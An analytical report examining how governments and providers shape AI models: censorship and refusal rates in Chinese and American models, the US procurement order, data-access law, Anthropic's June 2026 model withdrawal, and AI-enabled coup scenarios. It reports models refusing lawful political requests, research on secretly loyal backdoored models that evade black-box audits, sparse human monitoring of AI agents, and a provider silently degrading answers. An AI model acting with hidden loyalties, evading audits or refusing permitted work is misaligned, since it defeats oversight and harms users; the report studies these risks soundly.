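| Refused help with political activity in China (Liu and colleagues) | 86% | 23% (US models) |
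| Refused the same help in a foreign democracy (Liu and colleagues) | 24% | 0% (US models) |
| Wrote posts on harmless statements (Quelle and colleagues) | 88–99% | 70–100% |
| Wrote posts on claims critical of China (Quelle and colleagues) | 18–92% | 55–98% |

Chinese models differ in how often they write criticism of China. GLM 5.2, from Z.ai, wrote 92 per cent of the posts critical of China, while DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 18 per cent. The pattern extends beyond China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates for two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, when they were questioned in Russian.

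American models also refuse some requests to criticise governments. In tests run from Australia, where such criticism is legal, the Oversight Board asked ten commercial models, nine of them American, for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 per cent of requests about freer countries. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so these refusals are not an unavoidable result of building a safe model. The board could not determine why the other models refused.

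Refusal rates also miss evasive and slanted answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, 23 per cent of the Chinese models' answers sidestepped the request without refusing it, compared with 2 per cent in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that nine open-weight models steered their answers towards the Communist Party's position far more often than they refused. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, answered all 16 sensitive questions, but most of its answers were heavily slanted.

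The US government has published similar findings. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* that the Chinese model agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. The department has an interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the centre's earlier tests of DeepSeek's models showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But academic researchers outside the department found the same general pattern.

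### Whether the effect persists when others run the weights

A downloaded model runs without the provider's filters. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's own API rejected 20 questions sent to Kimi K2.6 about companies' annual reports. Eight were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes Xi Jinping. Another six, rejected for no apparent reason, were about the Japanese games company Nintendo. When the researchers sent the same requests through another company's service, Kimi answered all 20.

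Behaviour trained into a model stays in its weights. *R1dacted* (2025) presents 10,030 questions that trigger censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model itself. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the same questions, so the strength of the effect depends on the developer. R1's censorship also carries over to smaller models that learn from its answers, according to research cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

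Other developers can remove some of a model's censorship, but the removal can be incomplete. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes groups that edited R1's weights to make it answer political questions while keeping most of its ability. Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of R1 that it called decensored. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that the full version discussed the Tiananmen protests but a compressed version refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that paying customers were getting the compressed version.

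Chinese state guidance can also persist in a model's answers after the model stops refusing questions. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including products that others had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of this guidance. A Swedish government agency that counters foreign influence paid for the work, and the researchers relied on their own reading of the answers rather than on a score. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports a more hopeful result from CTGT, a company that trained smaller models on Chinese ones and compared them on 152 pairs of questions. A drawback of this method is that CTGT's models did much worse than Kimi on financial reasoning.

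### The American order against "woke AI"

The US government has used its purchasing power to influence what models say. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", a developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma.

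Contracts must include these principles. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor violated the principles and did not fix the problem in time, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model. The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must provide documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and must give users a way to report biased answers. They usually do not have to disclose the model's weights.

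Trump's order does not cover models sold to private customers, and he wrote in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate such models. It could still affect those customers, because a company may prefer to sell everyone the same model. But a vendor could instead satisfy the government with documents or separate system instructions. Much depends on how officials interpret "neutral", since they can cite the same words against a model that distorts history or one that gives an answer they dislike.

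There is little public evidence that the order has changed any model. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic scored Claude at 94 per cent for political even-handedness, but the company designed the test and had commercial reasons to want a high score. A convincing test would compare answers from a vendor's government and public versions, or from versions released before and after the order, and rule out ordinary updates as the cause of any difference.

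### Government access to users' data

A government's ability to use the panopticon effect depends partly on what the law lets it demand. The main American law on access to data abroad is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which came from a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant could not compel it to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed. Congress then changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court.

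Under the US CLOUD Act, a communications or cloud provider within US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it keeps the data. For example, an American investigator might want the stored requests of a clinic in Toronto that uses an American provider with servers in Canada. The investigator would normally get a warrant by persuading a judge that the requests are likely to contain evidence of a crime, then serve it on the provider. The judge can also forbid the provider from telling the clinic. The provider can contest the warrant, but the Act's procedure for conflicts with foreign law covers only countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, such as Britain.

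Storing data abroad can still help because local privacy law applies. Under the EU's data protection rules, for example, a foreign court order alone is generally not a valid reason to transfer personal data. But the provider may then face conflicting demands from two governments. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened.

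The data is better protected if a company outside American control runs the servers, or if the provider keeps no copies. But a court can override a promise to delete data. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted, for a copyright lawsuit brought by the *New York Times*. Encryption with a key that only the clinic holds would protect stored files, but not requests while the provider is answering them.

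Chinese law is broader and gives companies less chance to resist. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the 2021 Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when police or security agencies seek data. A company could not expect to defeat such a demand in court, because China's courts are not independent. The 2021 law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. DeepSeek's privacy policy says it stores users' data in China. If the data were moved to Singapore, Chinese officials could not easily seize it, but they could still press a Chinese parent company that was able to retrieve it. If the clinic ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computer, DeepSeek would not receive the notes.

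### Documented demands and feared ones

The Chinese filing rules, the regulator's 2025 campaign and the American purchasing order are all on the public record. Some government demands for data are too, including the PRISM programme and a 2025 warrant for OpenAI's records on a ChatGPT user. American investigators obtained that warrant in an ordinary criminal investigation because they suspected the user of running child abuse websites.

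Other claims have much less evidence behind them. The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine the Trump administration secretly demanding changes to a model's answers before allowing its release, but it cites no actual demand and relies on the administration's record elsewhere. Osmonbekov notes that neither the Oversight Board's results nor those of Waight and colleagues show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. In 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek shared user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but did not make the evidence public. Chinese law would allow such sharing, but that does not prove it happened.

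The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because secrecy orders can bar providers from disclosing data requests, and a provider that has quietly changed its model's answers has little reason to say so.

### How outsiders could detect a covert change

Researchers can ask a model a fixed set of questions repeatedly, including after each update. Suppose a model refuses 2 per cent of questions on a topic and a covert change raises that to 10 per cent. By a standard statistical calculation, a tester needs to ask about 140 questions before the change and 140 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Pan and Xu's set is about that size but covers many topics, so it could easily miss a change confined to one.

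Testers can help locate the cause by changing one thing at a time. They can swap the country in a request, as Liu and colleagues did, or send the same request through different companies, as the finance researchers did with Kimi. If an answer appears on one route but not another, a filter or system instruction is a more likely cause than the model's weights. Testers also need to judge what the answers contain, because a model that stops refusing may start giving slanted answers.

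Researchers can examine a model's internal activity when its weights are open. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared this activity across different models without specifying in advance what differences to look for. It found that both DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 contain a pattern associated with alignment with the Chinese government, and used 30 neutrally worded questions to measure how the pattern affected their answers. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model because they see only its answers.

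Government testers have better access, but De Mooy reported that the administration has told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick in August whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

None of these methods can show who asked for a change. Quelle and colleagues often could not tell trained behaviour from filtering. Liu and colleagues stress that their results do not show that regulation caused the refusals. Proof would usually have to come from inside the company or the government. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a law or informal official pressure has influenced an answer. Google, Meta and X already publish some information about government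 requests to remove content from their platforms.

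## What happens to organisations that depend on a withdrawn model

Withdrawing a model, unlike covertly changing it, leaves a record in error logs, complaints and sometimes lawsuits. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Fable's users went without the model for 19 days, one day longer than the government's licence requirement lasted.

### Who lost what

GitLab, whose tools help programmers store and test code, had put Fable in its chat assistant. After the shutdown, everyone who selected Fable there got an error, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), a public incident record. GitLab's engineers removed Fable from the product, and users had to pick another model by hand. GitLab's rival GitHub suspended Fable in every version of its coding assistant, Copilot, on the day of the order. GitHub (2026) told customers that all other Claude models still worked.

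For some jobs the other models were poor replacements. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how a writer for the technology site had been making solid progress on a software development task with Fable. The writer found Opus 4.7 and 4.8 "much less accurate", and the work stopped. This is one person's impression, but incident records would miss this kind of loss because the replacement models were running normally.

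Legion LegalTech, the legal software company that sued over the order, made the most serious claim. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could not regain ground lost to competitors during the suspension, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion had reason to use strong words because it planned to ask for an injunction, which would require it to show irreparable harm. Fable had been on sale for only three days before the shutdown, and Legion dropped the case before a judge could assess the claim.

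The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). The Next Web reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost their tools without warning, and that the United States refused Britain's request for an exemption. A hospital could have started trials of Fable in three days, but could hardly have rebuilt patient care around the model. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the record of a House of Lords exchange on 16 June, neither the minister nor the peers who questioned her gave a count of affected users.

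The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, was still evaluating both models when it lost access. The order was issued over a security flaw, but it also interrupted an ally's security testing.

Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure includes everyone who could use the model, whether or not they relied on it. None of these companies or officials estimated the total cost to users.

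### Why separate cloud platforms failed together

Organisations often buy a service through two routes so that a fault in one leaves the other working. Fable's customers seemed to have this option. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered the model through Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon runs on its own infrastructure, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs (AWS, 2026). Bedrock served Fable from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm, according to Channy (2026), who writes for AWS. A power cut in Virginia would normally have left Stockholm running.

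The licence requirement applied to the model, wherever it ran. Within hours of the order, AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a page on a site that tracks outages, reproduces the notice and classes the incident as minor. Customers of Anthropic, Amazon and GitHub had different contracts and technical connections, but all lost Fable. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent suppliers at once. Using the Stockholm servers to keep data in Europe did not protect European customers from an American order to the model's owner.

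On 1 July Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to re-enable the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Amazon's customers seem to have had a short wait, since Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a developer's test there dated the same day.

### Why older Claude models softened the blow

The order covered only Fable and Mythos, so customers could return to Opus 4.8 under the same contract, often by changing little more than the model's name in their software. For example, a vendor that had moved a clinic's letter-writing software to Fable on 10 June could go back to the model it was using on 8 June. Most customers lost a recent improvement rather than a system they had relied on for months.

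Many Copilot customers had probably not started using Fable. GitHub was introducing it gradually, and administrators of business accounts had to turn it on. They also had to accept that Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days, which it did not do with the other Claude models in Copilot.

These circumstances make June a mild test of dependence. An order covering every Claude model would have left Anthropic's customers with no familiar version to return to. If the order had come a year later, many would have built products that only Fable could run well, as ServeTheHome's writer had begun to do. Anthropic has since made the older model, Opus 4.8, answer automatically when Fable's new filter blocks a request, and the user receives a notice.

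### What contracts offered

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allowed the withdrawal. They let the company suspend any part of its service if the law prohibits providing it, and exclude all liability for the customer's resulting losses. Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice and to resume service as soon as reasonably possible. Customers had accepted this risk before June. *Unilateral Suspension Right*, a record from ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, contains the same clause in a copy captured on 11 May.

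Legion's complaint referred to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). If Legion had bought access on the standard terms, that right was subject to the suspension clause, which may be one reason it sued the government and not Anthropic.

Other providers' standard contracts are little better for customers. *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) surveyed 20 of them, including some from American, European and Chinese companies. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), by the London law firm Bristows, draws on research by the same university group. It explains that providers often treat a government order as force majeure, an event outside their control that excuses them from performing, while the customer usually still has to pay. An uptime guarantee may not help either, because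 the provider can argue that a suspension required by law is not an outage, as Terms.Law points out.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. Bristows suggests asking for proper notice, a right to leave without penalty if a leading model becomes unavailable, and a lower fee if the service falls back to a weaker one. For individual subscribers, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) cites a Forbes report that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. Such refunds do not cover the work that stopped.

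### An illustration of the cost

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a workflow is worth 10,000 a day to a company and the model behind it disappears for 19 days. If the company does nothing, it loses 190,000. If it switches to a fallback, its loss is

L = V × [d + (1 − q) × (T − d)] + M

where V is the workflow's daily value, T is the length of the withdrawal in days, d is the number of days before the fallback works, q is the share of the original value that the fallback provides, and M is the cost of migration.

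Suppose the company needs five days and 15,000 to move to a fallback worth 80 per cent of the original. It loses 50,000 in the first five days, then 2,000 a day for 14 days, which adds 28,000. With the migration cost, the total is 93,000. If the fallback is ready within half a day, the company loses 5,000 before the switch and 37,000 after it, or 42,000 in all.

| Response | Days before switching | Value of fallback | Loss |
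|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the model to return | – | – | 190,000 |
| Migrate after the withdrawal | 5 | 80% | 93,000 |
| Use a fallback prepared earlier | 0.5 | 80% | 42,000 |
| Use a weaker fallback prepared earlier | 0.5 | 50% | 97,500 |

The last two rows leave out the yearly cost of keeping the fallback ready. Preparing a fallback with 80 per cent of the original model's value saves 51,000 compared with migrating after the withdrawal. If the company expects one such withdrawal every five years, it should pay no more than 10,200 a year to keep that fallback ready. A fallback with half the original's value that is available the same day costs the company more than a better one that takes five days.

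With these figures, migrating is better than waiting only if the withdrawal lasts nearly seven days or more, which is also easier to judge afterwards than at the time. On 15 June Bristows still thought the dispute might end quickly, so waiting was not careless.

The formula assumes that none of the work lost during an outage can be recovered. A clinic could reduce its loss by typing its letters by hand or sending some of them late. A software vendor whose customers left during the outage would lose more than the formula predicts. Fable also returned with the stricter filter, and after 7 July subscribers on most paid plans had to buy usage credits to use it.

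### Two earlier withdrawals outside AI

In 2025 Microsoft was involved in two disputes over withdrawn services. The first concerned the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes people for war crimes and other grave offences. In February President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. According to court staff in an Associated Press report from May, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (excerpted in De Martin, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Khan's British bank accounts were also blocked.

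Microsoft disputes part of this story. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped serving the court and had stayed in contact with it when disconnecting Khan's account, according to Techzine. Another Microsoft executive later told a British parliamentary committee that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off Khan's email. Microsoft then asked Parliament to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Khan evidently lost the account, but who made the decision remains in dispute.

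The second case involved Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns about 49 per cent. The European Union sanctioned Nayara in July 2025, and within days Microsoft suspended its email and other services. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the refiner. Nayara complained that it could not access its own data even though it had paid for its licences, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off, while the case was before the court.

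Unlike the June shutdown, the sanctions in both cases named a particular person or company. Users can switch to another model when a government orders one withdrawn, but a sanctioned user may be refused by every supplier that fears the sanctioning government. Khan had to find an email provider less exposed to American pressure, and another American provider might have been no safer. Losing email also means losing years of correspondence, whereas Fable's customers mostly kept their own files and code.

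Nayara recovered its service faster than Fable's customers did, and it could take its complaint against Microsoft to a court in its own country. Two cases are too few to tell how much the lawsuit mattered. Microsoft may have had commercial reasons to restore the service anyway, since India is a large market for it.

### How a threat changes behaviour without being carried out

A company that sees a one-in-ten chance of losing 190,000 this year has an expected loss of 19,000, and it could reasonably spend up to that amount to avoid the danger. It could prepare a fallback or change suppliers, but it could also turn down a client or drop a public criticism that might annoy officials. The government would then get what it wants without acting, and perhaps without knowing. A vague threat can affect more people than a precise one, because everyone who might be covered has to guess whether they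 are.

Contractors and non-governmental organisations cut back their work for the International Criminal Court because they feared becoming targets of American authorities, according to current and former staff in an Associated Press report quoted in Belshaw's *The International Criminal Court’s chief prosecutor has lost access to his email*. Leaders of one organisation would not even reply to the court's emails. Sanctions gave these groups legal reasons for caution, but the staff described them as reacting to what might happen to them, not to action already taken.

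After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, several of the company's customers reportedly began looking for alternatives (WIRED, *Anthropic Sues Department of Defense Over Supply-Chain-Risk Designation*), even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the "vast majority" would not need to change anything. Some of their caution went beyond what the designation required.

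There is less evidence that the June shutdown drove customers away. French politicians urged Europeans to back domestic suppliers such as Mistral, but that is not evidence that customers switched. Anthropic had more paying American businesses than OpenAI in August by Ramp's count, which would not reveal whether some of them had added a second provider.

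## What this leverage could do as AI takes over more work

In 2026 the US government used its power over AI providers to stop products and frighten off customers. That power would matter more if a few companies' models did much of the work that officials, soldiers and office staff do now, because a leader would then need the cooperation of fewer people.

### Why leaders have needed many people

A decree has no effect until clerks process it, officers pass it on and somebody enforces it. Any of these people can refuse, stall or call a journalist. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Commanders of the units they sent to the Russian parliament refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days.

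Refusal can also spread. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to AI, cites the political scientist Singh's work on how military units decide whether to obey. The units look for signs of who is in control and who else is likely to join in, so a few early refusals can make a coup fail even if most units would otherwise have gone along with it.

Large civilian projects need willing workers too. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. With AI workforces, a small group could do as much without persuading so many people that the work was acceptable. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who pay taxes and might rebel. Hadshar expects that reason to weaken if AI companies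 come to provide most of a government's revenue. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that AI could let a totalitarian government watch and control a population without recruiting millions of functionaries.

Suppose an unlawful order needs 200 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent. If AI takes over the work of 195 of them, the chance that at least one of the remaining five does so falls to 5 per cent.

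These figures are invented, and AI models can refuse too. But copies of one model share the same training, so 195 copies behave more like one official. If the model also has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the total chance of a refusal rises from 5 per cent to 6. If the provider has trained it to refuse such orders nine times in ten, the total is about 90 per cent, slightly higher than with 200 people. Automation could therefore make unlawful orders easier or harder to carry out, depending on how the provider trains the model and who can make the provider change it.

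AI companies have gone furthest in replacing people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week. People read about 50 of these, or at most roughly one in a million of all records, flagged or not. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model. The report's main concern is AI agents pursuing goals of their own, but there would also be fewer colleagues to notice if an executive misused the company's models.

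### How a small group could take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most developed account in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought. They argue that a few people, or even one, could seize power in an established democracy by using AI that surpasses human experts in skills useful for a coup, such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They describe three routes.

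A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leader could do this openly, because it could look like an ordinary chain of command. Human soldiers can recognise an unlawful order and refuse it, but a model trained simply to obey would not judge whether an order is lawful. The "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth wanted in the Pentagon's AI contracts limits the Pentagon to lawful uses, but it does not provide for anyone outside the Pentagon to judge whether a use is lawful.

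The people who build a model could instead make it secretly loyal to themselves. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarizes a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed tendency, deliberately put into a model, to advance the interests of a particular person or group. An army could buy and test such a system without detecting the loyalty.

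One experiment provides some evidence that testing could fail in this way. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained open-weight models to favour one politician in certain conversations and behave normally otherwise. Testers who could only question the models found nothing unless they already knew which politician to look for, and seldom succeeded even then. An automated check of the training data found the planted examples, although it became less precise when they made up a smaller share of the data. The models were small, and their loyalty was far narrower than a coup would require. But the experiment suggests that a government buying a closed model would need to see how the provider trained it.

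The third route is exclusive access to a very capable model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an earlier Apollo Research report, describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their firm's next system and gradually use it to gather power. A senior official with authority over the company could do the same. Such a group would use the AI to plan, persuade or hack until they were strong enough to take over.

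Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar describes a fictional company, Apex AI, that wins seats on a government council and supplies the AI systems that draft the council's proposals and filter its information. When citizens ask their AI advisers about a merger that would strengthen Apex, the advisers argue for it. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a leader tightening control over existing institutions is probably more plausible than a coup, because it needs no separate group of plotters.

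The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode featuring Davidson, estimates a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. This is a judgement that can't be checked against past cases, because no such coup has happened.

### The proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to make and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent institutions. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

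The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it would be to agree on the rules. A model that refuses unlawful orders has to follow someone's definition of "unlawful". If the provider decides, the government can object, as Trump did, that a private company is overruling elected officials. If the government decides, the rule gives little protection against it. A legislature could write the rule and let courts and outside auditors check it, but an administration would still control the systems day to day. Hadshar concedes that people in authority might remove a safeguard as soon as it became inconvenient.

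Buying from several providers resembles an old defence against coups called counterbalancing, in which a ruler divides armed force among rival organisations. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that the equivalent for AI works only if no single group can disable every means of recovery. Three American providers would be a good defence against a plot inside one company, but a weaker one against a president who could threaten all three.

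### Giving one side better AI

A government could also give its allies better AI than their rivals have. In a hypothetical from the Center for American Progress, the Republican National Committee gets new models before an election and the Democratic National Committee does not. There is no public evidence that any administration has favored its allies this way. In a similar hypothetical, a president blocks one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

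The advantage would depend on how much better the model was than public ones and how long one side had it to itself. OpenAI reportedly waited about 12 days for approval to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. A campaign that used a slightly better model to draft leaflets and analyse polls for 12 days would gain little, since its opponent could still use the best public model.

A political party with a model as good at hacking as Mythos could find and repair flaws in its own computers while its opponent's remained exposed. This protection would be valuable even if neither party attacked the other, since Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 election. Access to Mythos stayed restricted after the export order ended, so this advantage could last through a whole campaign.

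The excluded party might never find out. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model, and perhaps to let Congress overrule the restriction. Disclosure would make the abuse easier to detect, but a list of approved users alone would not show whether they all received the same model.

A provider can give some users a weaker service without telling them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an article from a Washington think tank, reports that when Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June, requests that looked like attempts to train rival models on Fable's answers were silently sent to an older model, Opus 4.8. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June. Anthropic did this to protect its technology, not for political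 reasons, but it could have used the same mechanism to give one group of customers worse answers.

### Testing the assumptions

The argument that a small group could use AI to seize or entrench power depends on a large and lasting gap between the AI available to insiders and the AI available to everyone else. In June 2026 the Stimson Center cited an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models were six to nine months behind the leading closed ones. The center expected an open model with Mythos's abilities within a year. If these estimates hold, insiders would have only months to turn their advantage into lasting control.

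A lead of a few months could matter more if progress speeds up. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double about every four months, so a lag of six to nine months puts the leader roughly 3 to 5 times ahead. If capabilities doubled every two months, the same lag would put the leader 8 to 23 times ahead. The gap is also wider when it includes models that companies use internally but have not released. Hadshar expects the gap to grow if AI begins improving itself rapidly, but she accepts that this may not happen, or may end quickly, and that competition may keep strong models widely available.

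Another assumption is that courts are weak. American courts do rule against the government, as Judge Lin did in the Anthropic case, but her injunction came almost four weeks after Trump's order, and the Legion case ended without a ruling. Courts also depend on officials to carry out their decisions. If one official controls the AI system that does an agency's work, there may be no subordinates left to insist on obeying the judge. But a model that the agency has set up to follow court orders might do so more reliably than reluctant staff.

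The argument also assumes that people would refuse orders that AI would follow, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Federal agencies began carrying out Trump's order against Anthropic the same day, although Lin later found the order unlawful. Dropping a software supplier is much less serious than attacking a parliament, so this does not show what the same officials would do in a coup. Some staff at AI companies, by contrast, publicly supported a competitor against the government. Companies that replaced most of their staff with AI would lose much of that resistance.

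A would-be dictator would also have to trust the AI. Pistillo and colleagues stress that companies cannot yet guarantee that their systems pursue the intended goals. A leader who replaced the army with AI would depend on the AI's provider and on training that nobody fully understands. That might deter a careful plotter, though a reckless one could still do great damage.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone predicting one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. In 2026 the United States still had competing AI companies, elections that went against the president's party and judges willing to rule against him. The argument is therefore about what could happen if several of these checks weakened together, not about present conditions.

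### Few holders or many

Wider access to advanced AI is the obvious way to reduce concentrated power, but it also creates a serious risk of misuse. According to *What is an AI singleton?*, from an AI safety textbook, misuse by members of the public becomes more likely as more people have advanced AI, while misuse by governments becomes more likely when a narrow group controls it.

If each holder of a dangerous model had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of trying to cause mass harm with it, the yearly chance of an attempt would be about one in 10,000 with ten holders. With a million holders, an attempt would be almost certain, so safety would depend on stopping nearly every attempt. People who fear this outcome argue that no defence will work against every new weapon AI might help to invent, and that a few controllable holders are safer. Some add that a ruler with secure power and plentiful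 resources would have less reason for cruelty, since greed and fear of rivals motivated much past repression.

Unlike ordinary users, however, the ten holders might control an army, a tax system or everyone else's access to AI. If each had a 1 per cent chance each year of abusing that position, the chance of at least one abuse would be nearly 10 per cent a year. The hope that secure power improves people is also hard to test, because no ruler has ever been secure in the required sense. If that hope were wrong, the ruler's subjects could not correct the mistake.

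The Stimson Center accepts that temporary limits on Mythos may have been right, but thinks long-term restrictions give too much power to a few companies and agencies. It favours repairing vulnerable software and strengthening defences instead, and criticises the administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. This approach works best against hacking, where defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws before attackers do. It helps less against an attack that leaves no time to prepare.

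There are options between limiting the strongest AI systems to ten holders and giving them to a million. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose sharing these systems with several institutions, which would let courts, legislatures, opposition parties and independent auditors use them without making them public. Choosing those institutions fairly would be hard, and a government that picked only its allies would recreate the problem.

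### What would raise or lower concern

| What to watch | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions inside AI companies | AI agents approve releases or changes to their own monitoring | Named people approve them, and outside assessors can check |
| Gap between withheld and public models | It lasts longer, or grows while progress speeds up | Public models keep catching up within months |
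| Early access | Officials choose partners secretly, and the choices favour one party | Published criteria, with the opposition and courts included |
| Government and military AI | One provider, and systems that obey an individual leader | Several providers, legal limits and records that outsiders can inspect |
| Court rulings against the government | Officials ignore or evade them | Officials comply promptly, including in automated systems |

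Some of these signs are hard to see from outside. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies disclose how much work they have handed to AI only voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own measures. They propose a common reporting standard that covers how much of the work AI does, who reviews it, and who makes the decisions.

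## Open-weight models as a fallback

A small group gains a lasting advantage from keeping AI to itself only if everyone else must rely on much weaker models. Published weights narrow that gap. They also let an organisation keep its own copy of a model and run it if its usual provider cuts it off.

### What a copy of the weights secures

Fable's customers lost access in June because its weights were on computers that Anthropic and Amazon controlled. Nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model running on a clinic's own computer. An official would have to find the clinic and order it to stop, and doing that for thousands of users takes far more effort than sending one letter to one company.

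Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store weights locally, with enough computing power to run them, because a hosted copy can become unavailable as easily as a closed model. The US president sought similar protection in a June 2026 memorandum, which directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

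Like the Pentagon's copies of Claude Gov, a downloaded model does not improve. It contains no information about events after its training, and no one is obliged to fix its flaws, so a clinic that relies on one needs someone to keep publishing newer models.

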